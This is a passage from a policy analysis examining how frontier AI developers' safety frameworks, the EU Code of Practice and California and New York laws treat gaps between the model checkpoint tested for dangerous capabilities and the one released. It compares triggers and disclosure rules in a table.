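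A developer will do most of its comparison with tests that are easier to run, and the results may not track those from harder ones. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview performed almost the same on the longest of AISI's small tasks. On the simulated networks, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished Cooling Tower, while the newer Mythos checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The small samples leave some doubt about the size of this gap. But AISI's smaller tasks test individual skills, while the networks require a model to chain dozens of steps together, so a model could probably improve at one without improving at the other.

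A developer that has run both the exam and the human trial on several earlier models can check whether models with similar scores on the cheaper exam also had similar trial results. Four or five models are enough to reveal that the exam is a poor guide to trial results, but too few to establish that it is reliable. The set should include some models that differ mainly in their post-training, as A and B do.

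The cheap test is more useful as a warning. If B's upper limit exceeds the margin on an exam, the developer has reason to repeat the trial, even if the exam is an imperfect guide. If B passes, the developer can use a small budget to repeat the part of the trial where A's participants failed. Suppose none of ten biologists got past a critical step with A, and two of five get past it with B. The developer should then stop using A's trial as evidence that people can't complete the step with B's help, even though the difference isn't significant at the usual level (Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.10).

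## What do company policies and laws require when the tested and released checkpoints differ?

Company policies and laws rarely require developers to compare their checkpoints carefully. Few of these rules mention checkpoints. Most concern whole models and call for new tests when one model is much more capable than the last. Some developers will compare checkpoints voluntarily, though this takes time and money and may show that they have to repeat a trial.

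### Anthropic's former trigger

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to repeat its full set of dangerous-capability tests when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, measured by tests in risk-relevant domains, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) applied the rule to Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, three months after Opus 4. The new model met neither condition, so the policy did not require new evaluations, but Anthropic ran automated ones anyway.

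Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) uses effective compute to express an improvement in performance as the extra training compute that would have produced it. If a new pretrained model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with four times the compute, effective compute has risen fourfold. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining. It had no equivalent metric for later improvements, so it measured them by the number of months that had passed.

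Neither condition would have helped much in week 6. Checkpoint B had five more weeks of training than A, far short of six months, and all of it was post-training. If capability rose by 0.02 a week, as in an earlier example, it would rise by about 0.52 in six months, roughly ten times a 5-point margin.

The rule was meant for deciding when a successor had changed enough to justify another round of slow, expensive tests, not for protecting a margin like that. A coarse trigger is reasonable for deciding when to retest. The rule didn't specify which checkpoint of the successor to test, or what should happen if training continued after the test.

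Anthropic's policy required a full assessment to include informal forecasts of how much further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next round, but it set no method for making them. Such a forecast is an allowance for C_B − C_A. If a model was only just below a threshold, the staff member responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. They could also order a full assessment when neither condition applied.

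The first version of the policy, from 2023, had stricter written requirements, with a three-month interval between assessments and a sixfold buffer below each threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that one round of tests finished three days late and that the delay had allowed better elicitation, so the company extended the interval to avoid rushed work. It dropped the buffer because its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. The longer interval leaves more time for capabilities to grow untested, but hurried tests have a wider elicitation gap.

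### Anthropic's current rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, no longer has the fourfold or six-month condition. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish a separate risk analysis when it deploys a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, a similar duty applies within 30 days if Anthropic finds it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

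The trigger used to require tests and now requires Anthropic to publish an analysis. The policy gives no number for "significantly", and Anthropic decides for itself what counts. This avoids false precision but makes it hard for an outsider to show that the company should have published an analysis and didn't.

The choice of baseline matters more for checkpoints. Suppose the tested checkpoint, A, scored 0.30 on a dangerous task, the released checkpoint, B, scores 0.45, and an older model with a published analysis scored 0.50. B is far more capable than A, but the trigger doesn't apply because B isn't more capable than every model already analysed. This makes some sense, since the public already has an analysis of a stronger model, but it is less reassuring if the older model had safeguards that B lacks.

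Anthropic's policy does not specify which training checkpoint the company must test. It requires capability evaluations for each model in a Risk Report, and an "appropriate justification" when the company analyses similar models together. It does not say whether two checkpoints count as separate models. If they do, Anthropic must justify relying on one checkpoint's results for the other.

An outside reviewer could still ask about differences between the tested and released checkpoints, since reviewers judge whether a Risk Report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. But a full external review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, requests one, or if the report has significant redactions and covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research.

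### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, is more specific about which model version to test. Its evaluations are meant to approximate what an attacker could extract from the "deployment candidate model". Testers should use the most capable settings, the best available agent software and a version that almost never refuses, which may have to be a separate variant. The framework doesn't specify how closely that variant's other training must match the candidate's.

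Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment. Slower tests, such as expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, are for when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, wants more evidence. The framework does not limit how much further training a model may receive after these slower tests.

OpenAI's rule for updates is partly circular. An incremental update falls under its framework if it brings "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but OpenAI may have to test the update to find out whether it does. A fine-tuned version of a model that was below the High capability threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability rose significantly. Running a few quick tests on every update would make both rules workable.

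OpenAI's framework mentions checkpoints once. If the company forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it will "select an appropriate checkpoint during development" and apply the framework to it. The framework has no provision for deciding whether the result of this early test still holds several weeks later.

OpenAI plans to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which could change these rules. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI is adding safeguards earlier in development and applying tougher ones when it scales up post-training. In September, OpenAI still used the existing framework to rate GPT-6 Astra.

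Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind has moved away from numerical triggers for testing. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The third version, from September 2025, calls for a risk assessment when a new frontier model is first deployed externally. A later version of that model needs another assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The company therefore has to judge the later version before it knows whether a full assessment is due. It has no explicit rule for matching the tested checkpoint to the released one.

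### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Code gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for such models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models.

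Under that chapter, a developer carries out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the EU market. During development, it also runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, based for example on time, training compute or stage of development. These tests could reveal capability growth between A and B if the developer sets a trigger point late enough.

The chapter requires a developer to update its report to the EU's AI Office if, after release, further post-training, new tools or more computing at the time of use materially undermine the case that the model's risks are acceptable. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the update before making the changed model available. In week 6, B is the first version to reach the market, so the developer needs a complete assessment of the model, but the chapter doesn't explicitly ban using evidence from an earlier checkpoint.

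The Code's provisions on "similarly safe or safer" models are its closest equivalent to a rule for applying one model's results to another. They let a developer avoid some of the Code's duties by comparing a new model with a reference model that has already been through the full process. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and the developer must know of no other difference likely to increase the risk. The developer may disregard small gains that don't materially add to the risk.

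That is a sensible outline for comparing A and B, but the Code sets no numerical margin. The light benchmarks it accepts may also miss a gain that appears only in a three-day project.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results.

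The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its own published framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Two companies could therefore make the same change to a model and have different duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the California law and the EU Code, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

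The definition hardly matters for the week-6 release, because B is a new model and the developer must report on it whether or not it differs much from A. But the law requires assessments of "the frontier model" without requiring that every test use the final weights, so a summary of the week-1 trial could meet that requirement.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, with published frameworks and transparency reports, so it is likely to leave the same question open. It gives developers less time than California does to report serious safety incidents, but an incident report comes too late to help with a release decision.

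### Who would have to publish a comparison?

None of these rules expressly requires a developer to publish scores for both the tested and the released checkpoint.

| Rule | In force | What triggers a new assessment or report | Rule on the tested checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, former policy | Until February 2026 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | None in the trigger |
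| Anthropic, current policy | July 8, 2026 | A "significantly more capable" model; also a report every three to six months | None |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A new frontier model, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain | Tests should approximate the deployment candidate's full capability |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | First external deployment, or a materially better version | No explicit rule |
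| EU Code | AI Act duties since August 2, 2025 | Market release, or a change that undermines the risk case | No explicit rule for checkpoints before release |
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | A new or substantially modified model | No explicit rule |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's | No explicit rule |

Of the company policies, OpenAI's has the most useful disclosure clause. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its reasoning, and any other context about a model's development that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". If a trial on A was the main reason for releasing B without stronger safeguards, this should require OpenAI to disclose that the trial used A. It wouldn't require OpenAI to measure how much B differs from A, and OpenAI may summarise or redact what it publishes.

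A stronger clause in California's law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that presented A's result as B's, knowing that B was much more capable, would be taking a legal risk. One sentence naming the tested checkpoint might remove that risk, so the clause does more to discourage concealment than to get developers to compare the two checkpoints.

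In the EU, a developer that relies on a reference model must compare its own model with it. But the developer sends its detailed reports to the AI Office, and the Code calls for published summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office might therefore see both sets of scores while customers and independent researchers do not.

Any of these rules could also require the developer to name the checkpoint behind each dangerous-capability result and, wherever it isn't the released one, to publish both checkpoints' scores on the same automated tests. Many developers already run those tests on the released model, so the extra work would mostly be running them again on a checkpoint they have saved.
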